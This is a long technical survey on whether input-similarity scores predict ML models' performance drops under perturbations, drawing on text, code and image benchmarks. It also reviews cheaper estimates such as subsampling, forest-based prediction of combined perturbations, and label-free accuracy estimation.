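| ProverQA, medium | 0.954 | 0.809 | 72.9% | 68.1% |
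| ProverQA, hard | 0.957 | 0.795 | 57.8% | 51.9% |

The least similar examples caused the largest performance drop, but similarity poorly predicted the size of the drop. The change on SST-2, measured as one minus cosine similarity, was less than twice the change on medium ProverQA, but the performance drop was nearly seven times as large. The tasks differ in other ways, and the examples' labels changed only in SST-2.

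Similarity failed more clearly to predict accuracy loss in a control experiment on SST-2, in which Qiu and colleagues replaced some examples with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." These facts have almost nothing in common with the original sentences, yet they lowered accuracy only mildly. Accuracy fell far more with the reversed sentences, which closely resemble the originals, probably because they led the model to learn a misleading pattern about negation.

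The position of the altered examples also mattered. With 24 of the 32 SST-2 examples altered, Llama-2-7B scored 81.1% when the altered ones came first and 77.6% when they came last. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 83.4% when they came first and 97.1% when they came last. A score that averages similarity over the examples would not reflect these differences.

The largest recent models were much more stable. On SST-2, the biggest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected, but smaller models in both families still lost accuracy. On hard ProverQA, altering every example lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 85.9% to 84.6% for Gemma-4-31B. For these models, there is almost no drop for a similarity score to predict.

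### Code

*ReCode*, the benchmark behind the typing-error example at the start, perturbs four parts of a programming prompt: the task description, the function name, and the syntax and format of any code already given. Its Robust Pass measure counts a problem as solved only if the model solves all of several randomly perturbed versions, so the measured drop depends on the number of versions. If a model had an independent 95% chance of solving each version, it would solve all five versions of a problem only 77% of the time. Average similarity would be about the same for one version as for five, so a prediction of the drop fitted to one version would be wrong for five, and vice versa.

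Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, tested a system that translates COBOL, an old language still common in finance and government, into Java. They made about nine altered versions of each of 22 code passages, without changing what the code does. They checked 12 yes-or-no properties of the translation, such as whether the Java code compiled. An alteration changed at least one property about 29% of the time.

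Renaming variables had the largest effect, and gibberish names were more disruptive than slight changes that kept the original name recognisable. A similarity score would rank those two correctly. But spacing changes within lines, which would usually get a perfect chrF score, were among the most disruptive of the other perturbations. They had more effect than changes to comments, even though replacing a comment can alter far more characters.

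Ackerman and colleagues did not compute any input similarity, so these comparisons are only indirect evidence. The 29% counts improvements too, so it is not a performance drop. For example, moving a full stop to a new line often produced a translation that the Java parser could read when it could not read the original translation. Checking more properties would also raise the figure.

### Competence as a predictor

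A model's performance on a task may predict its stability better than the size of the input change does. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on six tasks of 100 questions each. They ran each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, the number of worked examples, the random noise in the prompt and the randomness of the model's output. An answer counted as consistent only if it was the same all 24 times.

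Average performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, equivalent to a correlation of 0.96. On film reviews, the easiest task, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. If their errors had been distributed randomly, consistency would have been 33% to 54%.

The correlation pools tasks of very different difficulty, which probably accounts for much of its strength. Equally competent models could still differ widely in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%, respectively.

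A model can also be consistent because it always fails. In a separate benchmark of questions about financial tables, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use as further evidence, Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest performance of 14 models (0.04) and the highest robustness score (0.63). That benchmark measures how much a model's score on each question varies, and the scores vary very little if they are nearly always zero.

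Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not measure the size of each change, so they do not directly compare the two predictors. They found that the choice of prompt variation explained at most about 0.5% of the variance in whether individual answers were correct. They consider this a minor effect, but most of the variance in correctness comes from some questions being harder than others. On a task with 73% accuracy, 0.5% of the variance means that the average accuracies for different variations have a standard deviation of about three percentage points, which could matter to a tester comparing perturbations.

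Other results also show limits to competence as a predictor of robustness. Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% on SST-2 with clean examples but fell to 56.9% when Qiu and colleagues altered all of them. In Golsefid's tests, GPT-4o mini was clearly better than Phi-4-mini on unaltered problems, but it lost an average of 12 points over the first five families, compared with four for Phi-4-mini. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their claim to light changes that preserve meaning, and did not test commercial models.

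A model's clean score also cannot rank perturbations within a single test, because it is the same for every configuration. A tester could use it to decide which models and tasks most need a robustness test, but would still have to find out which perturbations lower performance.

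## When do equally similar inputs cause very different drops?

A similarity score measures how much an input has changed, but the performance drop also depends on what the tested model has learned to use. In one experiment, a network trained on noisy pictures lost about 1 point of accuracy under noise, while a normally trained network lost 29. Under fog, however, the noise-trained network lost more than three times as much accuracy as the normally trained one. Both networks received the same altered pictures, so any similarity score would have been the same for both. Scores can also rank perturbations in the wrong order when the damage affects particular frequencies or regions, when perturbations combine, or when a search selects the inputs.

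### Two models and one score

Suppose perturbation a harms one model more than perturbation b does, but harms a second model less. Any score computed only from the inputs ranks a and b the same way for both models, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) gave an early and extreme example in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained networks on various image distortions and tested them on 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Two of the distortions, uniform noise (which adds a random amount to each pixel) and salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white), look much alike to people, at least in informal comparisons. But a network trained on either one did well on that noise and scored close to chance on the other. Even networks trained on every distortion except one of these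 noises reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing one, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found similar reversals with ordinary corruptions. They compared normally trained networks with networks of the same design trained on pictures with added Gaussian noise. The table gives the drops in percentage points, calculated from their accuracies and averaged over five severities. CIFAR-10-C applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to a set of small pictures.

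| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, normal | CIFAR-10-C, noise-trained | ImageNet-C, normal | ImageNet-C, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 28.5 | 1.4 | 33.3 | 6.1 |
| Glass blur | 39.5 | 13.2 | 34.4 | 22.1 |
| Fog | 6.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 | 26.9 |
| Contrast | 14.0 | 36.7 | 31.7 | 38.5 |

Across all 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, 57 of the 105 pairs are in opposite order for the two networks, which gives a Kendall correlation of −0.09. A score that ranked the corruptions perfectly for the normal network would therefore order fewer than half the pairs correctly for the noise-trained one.

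The disagreement also limits how well any fixed score can do on average, because when two models disagree on a pair, the score can be right for only one of them. If the models' rankings have a Kendall correlation of τ, the score's average correlation with the two rankings is therefore at most (1 + τ)/2. That limit is 0.46 for the two CIFAR-10-C networks and 0.65 for the ImageNet-C networks, which disagree on 23 of 66 pairs.

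Other kinds of training change the ranking less. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which trains a network on a varied mixture of altered pictures. On ImageNet-C, the rankings for the AutoAugment network and the normal one differ on only 8 of 66 pairs, so a fixed score could have an average correlation of up to 0.88 with the two rankings. The two-model argument shows that no fixed score can be perfect for every model, but a score could still be useful for models that rank perturbations similarly.

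More recent results are mixed. *From Code to Field* (2025) ranked 19 corruptions for each of five networks that diagnose disease in mango leaves. Impulse noise was the most damaging corruption for two networks, while shot noise, frost and contrast were each the most damaging for one. In *SwordBench*, accuracy drops were consistent across different underlying networks for only two of the 19 corruptions, shot noise and Gaussian noise. But *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 open video models and found two corruptions that were consistently difficult for them. A fixed score may therefore identify the corruptions that harm nearly every model, even if it ranks the rest incorrectly.

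Models that agree on which perturbation is worse can still lose very different amounts of accuracy. *uTHCD-C* (2026) added the same Gaussian noise to handwritten Tamil characters for several networks. Accuracy fell from 97.82% to 97.81% for ConvNeXt, from 97.77% to 84.69% for EfficientNet and from 97.73% to 68.35% for RegNet. Because the noise was the same and the three networks had almost equal clean accuracy, neither the similarity score nor the clean score would have predicted these differences.

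### Different questions and starting scores

The drop also depends on what the model has to do with the altered input. When *GRAPE-Bench* made videos look as if something on the glass were blocking the view, accuracy fell by 27.1 points on basic questions but only 14.0 on questions that required the most reasoning. This may be partly because accuracy on the harder questions was lower even with clean videos, so it had less room to fall.

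A corruption can also turn wrong answers into right ones. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that stronger corruption moved some originally wrong predictions towards the correct answer while doing more damage to originally right ones. It attributed the gains to unstable predictions rather than better recognition.

The drop can depend on the clean score because a corruption can correct some wrong answers as well as spoil right ones. In an example with invented numbers, a corruption spoils 20% of a model's right answers and corrects 10% of its wrong ones. A model that starts at 90% loses 18 points and gains 1, for a drop of 17. A model that starts at 50% loses 10 and gains 5, for a drop of 5. The corruption affects right and wrong answers at the same rates in both models, but the first model's drop is more than three times as large.

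### Frequency

A picture can be described as a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture, like the shading of a sky, while high-frequency waves change over a few pixels, like fine texture.

Yin and colleagues tested these frequencies separately by adding one wave at a time to each picture. All the waves had the same total size, so the altered pictures had the same RMS distance from the originals, apart from any clipping of pixel values. This distance was about 18 on the 0–255 scale for 224 × 224 ImageNet pictures. The normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some waves lowered its accuracy from 76% to below 30%. The PSNR would be about 23 dB for all these pictures, whether the added wave was harmful or harmless.

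In another experiment, they added noise of a fixed total size to the CIFAR-10 pictures but limited it to one band of frequencies. With noise in the lowest band, the normal network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained network or one trained on pictures altered to fool it. With high-frequency noise, those two networks did far better than the normal one. The frequency of the noise can therefore determine which network is more robust, even when the pixel distance stays the same.

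SSIM might separate some of these cases. Within a small window, a low-frequency wave looks much like a change in brightness, which SSIM penalises lightly. That light penalty would match the normal network's robustness to the lowest frequencies, but it could lead a tester to underestimate the performance drop in the noise-trained network.

Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the patterns each network learns to use. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures that kept only high frequencies, which people can barely see, and accuracy still exceeded 50%. A network may therefore depend on detail that counts for little in a score based on human vision. Training with noise makes this detail less reliable, so the network learns to use coarser patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb more.

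Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured a network's sensitivity to different frequencies from its response to tiny changes in each pixel. The frequencies it was sensitive to depended on the dataset, the training method and the network's design, so no single frequency weighting in a similarity score would suit every model.

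Frequency also doesn't fully explain the drops. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequency content as fog. A score based only on that average would be about the same for fog and the noise, but training on the noise made the network worse in fog. Its accuracy under the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a normally trained network.

### Region

A score that averages over the whole picture can fail to reflect where the damage is, both with the black square described earlier and with uneven distortion, as in the MIQD-2.5M pictures of Wang and colleagues. Suppose the object fills a fifth of a picture. Distortion of strength 1 on the object alone averages 0.2 over the whole picture, and so does distortion of strength 0.25 on the background alone. If the score falls in proportion to the distortion, both pictures get the same score, although the first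 may have lost what the classifier needs.

The important region also changes with the task, as with captions and questions about small details, but SSIM stays the same.

### Combined perturbations

Adding a perturbation can bring a picture closer to its original. Arif and colleagues point out that fidelity does not fall steadily as the number of perturbations rises, and noise followed by pixelation shows how this can happen. In the window used earlier to explain SSIM, noise with a standard deviation of 20 lowers the score to 0.68. If pixelation then replaces each block of four pixels with its average, the variance of the noise falls from 400 to 100. As long as the picture's own pattern is coarser than the blocks,

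SSIM = (2 × 400 + 58.5) / (400 + 500 + 58.5) ≈ 0.90.

The model's accuracy doesn't necessarily recover when SSIM does. A network that was never trained on blocky pictures might do worse on the pixelated version than on the noisy one.

Performance drops from separate corruptions don't simply add up either. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) estimates how much a robot-control model's risk of failure would fall without a particular corruption. For OpenVLA, one of the two models it tested, the camera images had both altered lighting and an altered viewpoint. Correcting only the lighting lowered the estimated risk by 0.04 and correcting only the viewpoint lowered it by 0.19, but correcting both lowered it by 0.86, close to the measured reduction of 0.85.

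The two separate effects add up to only 0.23 because either corruption alone could make the robot fail. Once one is present, the other can make the images much less similar to the originals but adds little to the risk of failure. The smaller figures are rough because the estimates for combined corruptions had an average error of about 0.10 for this model.

The lane-detection model mentioned at the start showed the opposite pattern, failing only when fog and motion blur were both present. For π0.5, the other robot-control model, the effects of corruptions mostly added up when combined. A similarity score doesn't show which pattern applies to the tested model, so it could rank every individual perturbation correctly and still misorder the combinations. Nearly all the configurations in a four-perturbation test are combinations.

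### Inputs chosen to cause failure

A random change and a deliberately chosen one can be equally large but have very different effects. In a simple linear model, changing the pixels by δ changes the output by w·δ, where w gives the model's sensitivity to each pixel value. If δ has length d and a random direction, the output typically changes by about ‖w‖d/√n, where n is the number of pixel values. If δ has the same length but points in the direction of w, the output changes by ‖w‖d.

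A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the chosen change has about 388 times the effect of a typical random one. Many real networks are close enough to linear over small distances for an attacker to exploit this.

Adversarial attacks search for these directions, usually within a fixed limit on pixel distance, to produce inputs that stay similar to the originals but make the model fail. A relation between similarity and performance drop that was measured on random noise therefore doesn't apply to them. Some attacks need thousands of trial runs on the model, but Yin and colleagues found that certain single waves, stronger than those in the first experiment, lowered ImageNet accuracy to below 10% and left the pictures recognisable.

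Choosing perturbations by a proxy causes a milder form of this problem, because the proxy often overestimates the drops of the highest-ranked ones. Suppose the true drops of 1,296 configurations follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5. The proxy adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, which gives it a correlation of 0.71 with the true drops. The highest predicted drop will average about 33 points, but the true drop for that configuration will average only about 22.

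If a tester uses one similarity score for fidelity and another to predict the drop, the Pareto front will favour configurations that are a small change by the first score and a large change by the second. For example, fog is a smaller change under LPIPS than under MS-SSIM. If the tester measured fidelity with LPIPS and took low MS-SSIM as a sign of a large drop, foggy configurations could reach the front even if the model handled fog well. Yin and colleagues' normal CIFAR-10 network lost only 6 points under fog.

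### What similarity can guarantee

Distance between inputs can guarantee an upper limit on the harm, provided that the model's loss is L-Lipschitz in that distance. This means that, for any two inputs x and x′ with the same correct answer,

|loss(x′) − loss(x)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

For a classifier, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right answer. If L is 50 and the distance is 0.1, the loss can rise by at most 5. A picture with p = 0.9 starts with a loss of about 0.1, so its loss could reach 5.1, where p is 0.006. Because this limit is consistent with anything from no harm to an almost certain error, it is not a useful estimate of the drop.

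A smaller L makes the guarantee more useful. With L = 5 and the same distance, the loss can rise by at most 0.5. A classifier is always right when p is above 0.5, which means a loss below 0.69. Any picture with a clean loss below 0.19 (p above about 0.82) will therefore still be classified correctly after the change. If 70% of the test pictures meet this condition, accuracy cannot fall below 70%.

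The limit does not show which of two perturbations is worse. With L = 50, a perturbation at a distance of 0.2 could raise the loss by up to 10, and one at 0.1 by up to 5, but the second may still do more harm. L has to cover the worst direction, and most ordinary perturbations probably raise the loss by far less than the limit.

The guarantee also depends on how the tester measures distance. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), a water-drop distortion of a lionfish picture changes at least one pixel value by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while false colours change no pixel value by more than 0.21. DreamSim, a network-based distance fitted to human judgements, reverses the order, giving 0.03 for the water drop and 0.41 for the false colours. Each distance therefore needs its own value of L.

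For some scores, no finite L exists. If distance is 1 − chrF, removing spaces usually produces a distance of zero, so the guarantee would require the loss to stay the same. But the prompt-formatting tests described earlier showed that spacing alone can change accuracy.

### Are quality and performance independent?

Drenkow and Unberath give a causal argument that ordinary image-quality scores should not predict performance. In their diagram, the image determines both the quality score Q and the model's answer. The answer and the correct label determine M, which records whether the model was right. Nothing else connects Q with M, so the two are independent once the image is fixed. They add that this still holds when the score compares the image with a clean original, as SSIM and LPIPS do.

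This independence holds trivially because Drenkow and Unberath assume that Q and M are deterministic. Fixing the image therefore fixes both, and two constants cannot vary together. Across different images, Q and M can still be strongly correlated. Suppose light, medium and heavy blur give average SSIM values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40%. SSIM and accuracy are then perfectly correlated across the three blur levels, even though both are fixed at each level.

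With X for the image, the covariance of Q and M across images has two parts:

Cov(Q, M) = E[Cov(Q, M | X)] + Cov(E[Q | X], E[M | X]).

The causal argument shows only that the first part is zero. A tester comparing perturbations cares about the second part, which can take any value.

The same argument would rule out scores that predict accuracy well. Another classifier's confidence is also a function of the image, so it is just as independent of M once the image is fixed. Yet in Drenkow and Unberath's tests, one classifier's average confidence often closely tracked another's accuracy.

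They explain such cases by adding features that both the score and the model use, and they state that these features make Q and M dependent even when the image is fixed. This doesn't follow if the features are computed from the image, because fixing the image would also fix the features. However, shared features can explain correlation across images. If a score and a classifier both respond to edges, blur that weakens the edges will affect both. The diagram can't show whether a particular score and model share features, so researchers have to find that out from data.

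Drenkow and Unberath also ran a test that varied the corruption but kept the original picture the same, much as in a perturbation test. For each ImageNet picture, they used each score to predict which of 76 versions, one clean and 75 corrupted, the classifier would get right. ZSCLIP-IQA, their task-based score, generally did best. When they instead fitted a separate predictor for each label, every score, including ZSCLIP-IQA, was barely better than guessing.

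They attribute this second result to fixing the label, which they say blocks the connection between Q and M. But their diagram does not explain the result, because the corruption and its severity still varied within each label and could affect both the score and the accuracy.

The evidence against quality scores must therefore come from measured correlations, which were weak for the four no-reference scores on ImageNet-C. But DISTS, which also has no direct link to the task, had much stronger correlations in the Machine Preference Database, so Drenkow and Unberath's conclusion does not hold for every score designed around human vision.

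## What cheaper measurements can a tester use instead?

A tester can most reliably reduce the work of a robustness test by measuring real drops on fewer inputs and for fewer configurations. Testing 1,250 of 10,000 pictures cuts the model runs by seven-eighths, and the tester can calculate the margin of error. Predicting the drops from combined perturbations, using tests of one or two at a time, reduces the work further but can miss interactions. Estimating accuracy without labels removes only the work of labelling or checking answers, and the average error of these estimates on corrupted pictures has ranged from about 2 to more than 20 percentage points. Another model's drops are a useful guide mainly when the two models had similar training.

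### Fewer inputs

To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin m at 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

randomly chosen inputs. For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of 2 points, n is about 1,540. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

A drop is the difference between two accuracies, so two separate samples would need more. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The p(1 − p) terms are 0.16 and 0.21, and they add up to 0.37, so each sample would need about 3,550 inputs. If the tester runs the same inputs before and after the perturbation, only the answers that change matter. With b for the share that go from right to wrong and c for the share that go from wrong to right, the formula becomes

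n = 1.96² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / m².

If 12% of answers go wrong and 2% go right, the drop is still 10 points, but 1,250 inputs are enough.

Pairing works because a picture that is hard when clean is usually hard when altered, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. It works less well when many answers change in both directions. If a perturbation turned 30% of the answers from right to wrong and 12% from wrong to right, the paired estimate would need about 3,720 inputs. A tester who already knew the clean accuracy from a full run could ignore the pairing and estimate the 62% accuracy on altered inputs from about 2,260.

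Using the same subsample for every configuration also makes comparisons between configurations more precise. However, about 65 of 1,296 intervals would miss the true value at the 95% level, and an unlucky subsample could push many of the estimates in the same direction. Subsampling also helps less on small benchmarks. With a set of 1,000 question pairs, a tester still needs about 560 of them to estimate the drop on that set to within 2 points. HumanEval, with 164 problems, is too small to subsample.

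When checking the answers is the main expense, a tester can combine a few expert checks with many automatic ones. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) discusses the difference estimate, a long-established statistical method that machine-learning researchers now use with models as automatic raters. Suppose a rating model marks 74% of 10,000 answers as correct. Experts check 500 of the 10,000 and find 70% correct, while the model marked 75% of the same 500 as correct. The model overestimates accuracy by 5 percentage points on the checked answers, so the tester subtracts 5 points from 74% and estimates that 69% of the whole set is correct.

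The gain in precision depends on how often the rater and the experts disagree. If they disagree on 9% of answers, the standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the 500 expert checks alone. A biased rater doesn't bias the estimate if the tester chooses the 500 answers at random. A paired subsample works the same way, with the clean results in place of the automatic ratings.

### Predicting combinations from simpler tests

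A tester can also save work by measuring only the simpler configurations. In *TestifAI*, Arif and colleagues run every test with at most two active perturbations and predict the results of tests with three or four.

If perturbations acted independently, a tester could measure accuracy under each one separately and multiply the results. A model that is right 90% of the time under the first perturbation, 80% under the second and 70% under the third would be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. Even without interactions, this calculation counts clean errors repeatedly. The object detector in *TestifAI* has a clean accuracy of 82.2%, so for three perturbations that did no harm, the product would be about 56% instead of 82%. Dividing by the clean accuracy once for each perturbation after the first corrects this.

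Second, different perturbations often cause failures on the same difficult pictures. In the example, accuracy under all three would be 70% if the failures overlapped completely and 40% if they did not overlap at all. Accuracy can also fall outside this range if the perturbations interact, for example if fog and motion blur together cause errors that neither causes alone.

Arif and colleagues propose checking independence with a χ² test, which adds up

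(measured − predicted)² / (predicted × (1 − predicted) / N)

over the tested pairs, where N is the number of inputs. Suppose the prediction for one pair is 0.72 and the measured accuracy on 1,000 inputs is 0.66. The result is 17.9, far above the usual limit of 3.84 for a single pair, so the tester rejects independence. With 10,000 inputs, a measured accuracy of 0.71 already gives 5.0. A large test set can therefore reject independence over an error of one point, which may not matter to the tester. The formula also treats the prediction as exact, although it comes from measurements with their own noise.

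Where independence fails, Arif and colleagues use a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. For three perturbations at six levels, the procedure is:

1. Measure the 91 configurations with at most two active perturbations: 1 clean, 15 single and 75 double.
2. Train 100 trees on the individual results. Each training example pairs a list of severity levels with whether the model got one input right.
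3. Use the forest to predict accuracy for the 125 configurations with all three perturbations active.

This takes 58% fewer inferences than measuring all 216. Adding an early-stopping rule increased the reduction to between 61.6% and 83% on the four image tasks but made no difference on the text task. The rule processes inputs in batches of 100 and stops when batch accuracy changes by less than 0.005 several times in a row. Accuracy on 100 inputs can only change in steps of 0.01, so the rule, taken literally, requires successive batches to have exactly the same number of correct answers. Two batches match about 7% of the time when accuracy is 80% and about 31% when it is 99%. The rule therefore stops early mainly when the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. A fixed subsample is easier to plan for and has a known margin of error.

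Arif and colleagues report an error below 7% in average accuracy over a group of configurations. The error was larger in the hardest region, reaching 10.9 points on one of the five tasks. In that region, all three perturbations are at level 3 or above, and the forest was not trained on any of the configurations.

For single configurations, over 90% of the errors were within 10 points. On small colour photographs and question pairs, all errors were within 5 points. But these figures cover all 216 configurations, including the 91 used for training. If every error above 10 points fell among the other 125, up to 17% of the predictions for those could be off by more than 10 points.

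The forest has a limitation that matters for heavy combinations. Each tree predicts an average of results it has already seen, so the forest can never predict an accuracy below the lowest it was trained on. If the worst pair leaves a model with 40% accuracy and a third perturbation takes it down to 20%, the forest will predict at least 40%. A formula that builds up the combined effect from the singles and pairs could go lower. With r for accuracy, 0 for clean inputs and a, b and c for the perturbations, one such formula is

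r(abc) = r(ab) × r(ac) × r(bc) × r(0) / (r(a) × r(b) × r(c)).

The formula allows for interactions between pairs of perturbations but assumes that the third perturbation adds no new interaction. Arif and colleagues compared the forest with boosted trees, neural networks and Bayesian networks, but not with this formula.

The share of configurations a tester can skip grows with the number of perturbations. With four perturbations at six levels each, 1 + 20 + 150 = 171 of the 1,296 configurations (13%) have at most two active perturbations. On most of the five tasks, the forest predicted well after training on 20% to 30% of the configurations, starting with the simplest. Training on the same number of randomly chosen configurations gave larger errors. Adding some combinations of three perturbations improved the predictions further, and Arif and colleagues recommend measuring a few when a tester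 suspects that three perturbations interact.

Low-order configurations are also worth measuring for their own sake. Across the eight fronts in *TESTNAV*, 92 of the 170 members have at most two active perturbations, although such configurations make up only 13% of the space. The share ranges from 5 of 20 on HumanEval with chrF to 21 of 27 on Tiny-ImageNet with SSIM. Nobody appears to have tested whether the forest's predictions can find the front members with three or more active perturbations. Neighbouring members of a front can differ by less than the forest's typical error, so a predicted front can only provide candidates to measure.

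The same method can predict input quality. Arif and colleagues trained a forest on the KID or BERTScore of the low-order configurations, then used it to exclude combinations whose inputs would probably be too damaged. Its predictions had an average error near zero on three tasks but about 0.1 on handwritten digits and traffic signs. For road pictures, they judged by eye that inputs were generally valid up to a KID of about 0.06, so an error of 0.1 would make such a limit useless.

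### Distances between datasets

A larger body of research tries to estimate accuracy on inputs that have no labels. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) used the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and spread of a classifier's activations on two sets of pictures. With a single activation, it is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²,

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. If the mean goes from 2 to 5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 3, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13.

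In one study, researchers made thousands of altered image sets by replacing backgrounds and applying three random transformations, such as rotation or a change of brightness. Each set's distance from the training set had a Spearman correlation of about −0.91 with accuracy, for both digits and photographs. This is among the strongest results for any input-level metric, and the altered sets were much like those in a perturbation test. The correlation may be strong partly because the distance was computed from the tested classifier's own activations, so it can differ between a robust model and a fragile one.

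Deng and Zheng then fitted a line relating distance to accuracy across these sets and used it to predict accuracy on real collections. They also trained a small neural network with the distance, the average activations and a summary of the activations' spread as inputs.

| Test set | Actual accuracy | Predicted from distance | Predicted by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
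| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

Caltech pictures have plain backgrounds, which makes them very different from the cluttered training pictures but easy to classify. The distance is therefore large even though accuracy is high. A perturbation that changes the activations a lot without hiding the object could have the same effect.

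The network's predictions are closer than the straight line's, but Deng and Zheng trained it on 1,000 altered photograph sets or 2,000 altered digit sets whose accuracy they had already measured. A tester with 1,296 configurations would have almost none left to predict after measuring that many. The straight line needed only about 50 measured sets, which is more realistic.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested the Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy, the distance on which KID is based, across many ImageNet classifiers. Most of the distances they tried helped predict accuracy on held-out types of synthetic corruption. None reliably predicted accuracy under natural shifts, meaning changes in how people collected the pictures, such as a move from photographs to sketches. This failure matters less for a perturbation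 test, which uses synthetic changes, than for predicting accuracy after deployment.

### Confidence and agreement

Guillory and colleagues had more success with the difference of confidences, which is the model's average confidence on clean inputs minus its average confidence on altered ones. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on clean pictures with an average confidence of 85%, and its confidence falls to 70% when the pictures are altered. The predicted drop in accuracy is 15 points, so the predicted accuracy is 65%. The subtraction cancels the classifier's usual 5 points of overconfidence, but if the alteration makes the classifier more overconfident, the predicted accuracy will be too high. On the harder natural shifts, this method reduced prediction error by about 46% compared with the alternatives.

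Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in 2022. The tester uses labelled clean inputs to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of these inputs below it equals the model's error rate on them. If the model gets 20% of clean inputs wrong and 20% have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 35% of the altered inputs fall below 0.62, ATC predicts a 35% error rate on them.

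Agreement methods compare several models. In the version Baek and colleagues published in 2022, the tester records how often pairs of models give the same answer on clean inputs and on altered ones, which requires no labels. If agreement and accuracy follow the same linear trend, the tester can fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate accuracy.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. The table gives Spearman correlations between predicted and actual accuracy for several of them. The ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C results cover only the highest severity.

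| Dataset | Type of change | ATC | Agreement | Difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Amazon (review text) | Different writers | 0.75 | 0.81 | −0.23 |
| CivilComments (text) | Demographic groups | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.10 |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | One patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.75 |

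ATC and agreement work well on most of the corruption sets but fail badly on the X-rays. Yu and colleagues suggest that failures like those on the X-rays happen when models are confidently wrong about certain groups. In a set of faces, for example, models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently misclassify blond men.

These correlations show whether a method ranks many models correctly on one dataset, but a tester wants to rank many perturbations for one model. Models that do better on clean inputs usually do better on altered ones too, so a method can get much of the ranking right without estimating the drops well.

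The size of the error is more informative for that purpose. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the average gap between estimated and actual error rates, in percentage points. COTT compares the model's predicted labels with the mix of labels in the clean set. FRAP, the paper's own method, adds CLIP as an outside reference.

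| Method | CIFAR-10 corruptions | CIFAR-100 corruptions | ImageNet corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 14.2 | 21.4 | 9.0 |
| ATC | 14.1 | 19.5 | 2.6 |
| Agreement | 8.6 | 16.9 | 7.7 |
| COTT | 9.6 | 13.7 | 2.1 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 3.2 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

If answers changed as often as in the first subsampling example, a paired subsample of about 100 to 200 labelled pictures would match an average error of 2 or 3 points on ImageNet, and one of 1,250 would have an average error of about 0.8 points. An error of 14 points on CIFAR-10 would hide most of the drops that a tester wants to find. ATC ranked models almost perfectly on the CIFAR-10 corruptions in the *ODP-Bench* tests, so a tester can learn little about the size of the error from a good ranking. However, the two comparisons used different models.

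FRAP blends the tested model's probabilities with CLIP's, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and checks how well the tested model agrees with the blend. Its average error over 18 datasets was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for COTT and 8.5 for ATC. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random predictions, the average error rose to 8.1, still below ATC's. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on CLIP's knowledge of the pictures.

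For language models, recent results support using confidence with care. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) argues that estimators trained on labelled questions learn which kinds of question are easy, and that this knowledge does not transfer to new kinds. It examines alternatives that need no such training: the model's token probabilities, the confidence it reports, and the consistency of its answers.

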